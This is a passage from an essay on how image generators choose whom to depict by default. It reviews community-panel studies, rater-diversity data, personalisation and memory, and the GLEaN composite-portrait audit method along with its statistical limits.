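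In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Rida Qadri and colleagues asked people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan to assess generated images of their own cultures. Participants found that the models failed to recognise some cultural subjects, depicted dominant groups by default, and repeated clichés. The researchers concluded that the images reproduced an outsider's view of South Asia.

Counting skin tones would miss most of these errors. For example, a picture of a Bangladeshi wedding could show people with plausible faces in another country's clothes. Automatic scores can also miss such mistakes, as they did in Oh and colleagues' editing test. Members of the community can usually judge such details better than the developer can.

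Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people for *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"*. Participants repeatedly saw the same reductive types and worried that generators would spread existing stereotypes. They also objected to having to experiment with prompts to get varied enough results. They suggested showing several different people for one prompt and publishing the prompt with the picture.

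A developer could answer a request for a picture of a disabled person with several different images, without choosing an ideal depiction. ChatGPT's thinking mode can already produce several images from one prompt. Developers could also publish the rewritten prompt with each image, so that viewers could tell whether the user requested a wheelchair. OpenAI's metadata and invisible watermark can identify an image as AI-generated, but they don't show what the user requested. Because the rewritten prompt could expose private information, users would need a way to remove it.

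Mack and colleagues report that their participants' wishes sometimes conflicted. Such conflicts are hard to avoid, partly because viewers can only go by what a picture shows. A wheelchair makes it clear that a picture includes a disabled person, but it repeats the most common stereotype. A picture of someone with chronic pain may avoid the stereotype but give viewers no sign that the person is disabled. Showing several pictures of different people helps, although many users will publish only one.

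*Whose View of Safety?* (Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset in which more than 600 people rated how harmful about 1,000 generated images were. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Their judgements differed significantly between groups, and the differences depended on what the picture showed.

Developers often combine raters' judgments into one label. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the raters, and 70% of its members find a picture demeaning, compared with 20% of everyone else. Only 30% of all raters object, so a majority vote labels the picture acceptable. A developer who sees only that label won't know that most of the group objected.

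DIVE shows that the choice of raters can change how an image is judged, even when every rater follows the same instructions carefully. It can't settle what a default should be, because its raters judged images one at a time.

Communities have a strong claim to be heard because they are harmed by bad depictions, but it is harder to decide who may speak for them. Twenty-five people can't authorise a default on behalf of all disabled people, and a company could recruit a panel that it expects to agree with it. A panel can still identify mistakes that outsiders miss, and its members can agree more easily that a picture is wrong than on the correct share of each group. Developers could publish a panel's objections and their own replies, including where the panel disagreed.

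### What users can change

Users can override a default by describing the person they want, and the looser rules Jang described allow more changes to a person's features. Users have a strong claim to decide what appears in their own pictures, and they usually know best what the pictures are for.

However, a user can get the default doctor by typing two words, while anyone who wants a different doctor has to notice the gap and add a description. Participants in Mack and colleagues' focus groups objected to this burden. Generators also make mistakes with explicit descriptions, as DALL-E 3 did in Spennemann's test, though newer models may follow instructions better.

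Personalisation moves some of this work to the software. OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalisation settings as one way to change who appears by default. In Midjourney's version 7, released in April 2025, personalisation is on by default. Users choose the images they prefer from a series, and the system adjusts later pictures to their taste.

A personal default is more convenient than a longer prompt, but it may be narrower than the user realises. Kay and colleagues found that people often choose pictures that fit the stereotype. A generator that learned from such choices could unintentionally show each user more stereotyped pictures of workers. Similarly, someone who picks pictures of attractive people for the colours or lighting could teach the system to make everyone more attractive.

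A related problem arises when the software remembers facts about its users. Suppose a user once mentioned being Korean and now asks for a picture of "a doctor". A Korean doctor might suit a leaflet for a clinic in Seoul, but the user might be writing about a hospital in Brazil. Under the 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether one remark about nationality is enough to change how the doctor looks. The software could ask the user, or show what it assumed and let the user correct it.

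ChatGPT Images 2.5 also added templates and shared prompts, which OpenAI presents as giving users more control. They give control to the person who writes them, but that person's choices can become the default for many others. If a popular template for a staff portrait specifies a slim young woman, everyone who uses it without reading the full text will get that depiction without having chosen it.

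People who run an open-weight model have the most control. They can skip prompt rewriting, set the guidance scale, or apply methods such as Fair Diffusion to choose their own mix of people. Few ordinary users have the time or equipment for this. Those who do can also remove a group from their images entirely, and a developer's policy can't reliably prevent this once the weights are public.

A user's right to choose is weaker when other people will see the picture. A private sketch affects almost nobody else, but a hospital's recruitment campaign may reach thousands of people who had no say in the prompt. The hospital is responsible for the pictures it chooses, much as it would be if it had hired models. It can exercise that responsibility only if its staff know that the generator filled in details they didn't specify.

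### Audits for people who don't read tables

Outside auditors can't change a default, but they can make it visible to people who can. Most audits produce statistics that few users will read. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tried portraits instead. Their method combines many generated faces into one:

1. Generate a large number of pictures from a short prompt, such as "a doctor".
2. Let software find 468 points on each face, and discard faces that turn or tilt too far.
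3. Rotate and resize the remaining pictures so that the eyes are always in the same place.
4. At each point in the picture, take the median colour across the whole set.

Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to make 40 slightly blurred portraits, each showing the kind of person the generator usually draws for a prompt. A classifier labelled only six as women. Five of these showed workers, including the nurse, the receptionist and the social worker, and the sixth showed the orphan. Criminals and marginalised people had darker skin than white-collar workers, and the social category of the prompt accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone. Emotion software also tended to rate darker-skinned portraits as angrier, though this may partly reflect a bias in the software.

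Six of the 40 composites show women, but the share of women among the generated people could differ from 15%, because a median doesn't show how large a minority is. If 60 of 100 aligned pictures are light at a certain point and 40 are dark, the median is light, just as it would be with a split of 95 to five. A generator that drew 40% women for every prompt might therefore produce 40 composites that all look like men. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that composites remove information about the spread, so an auditor should publish the counts as well.

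They then tested the portraits on a representative sample of Americans, with 291 usable responses. Some participants saw the portraits and others saw a table of the same results. Both groups recognised the gender and skin tone biases, and their trust in AI outputs fell by similar amounts. People looked at the portraits for an average of 56 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for the table, but understood the results no less well. Republicans who saw the portraits agreed more strongly that the patterns were a serious concern than those who saw the table (3.90 compared with 3.02). This result comes from one subgroup of a fairly small sample, so it needs replication.

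Because the method uses only finished pictures, an auditor can apply it to a closed commercial system without the company's permission. Repeating it after each release could show whether a default had changed, if the change was large enough to alter the median. An auditor's role is easier to justify than a government's or a developer's because auditors need no authority over the product.

Researchers who test image generators make choices that affect the result. Ding and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English and included "a welfare recipient", "a deportee" and "a drug dealer", which invite stereotypes more than "a person" does. They also used a single guidance setting, and guidance can change who appears. Since they released their software publicly, critics can run it with other prompts and settings.

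Ding and colleagues warn that people who see their composite portrait of "a felon" out of context may take it as evidence about criminals, when it is only evidence about Stable Diffusion. They explain how they made the portraits in their online exhibit, but someone can share a screenshot without the explanation.
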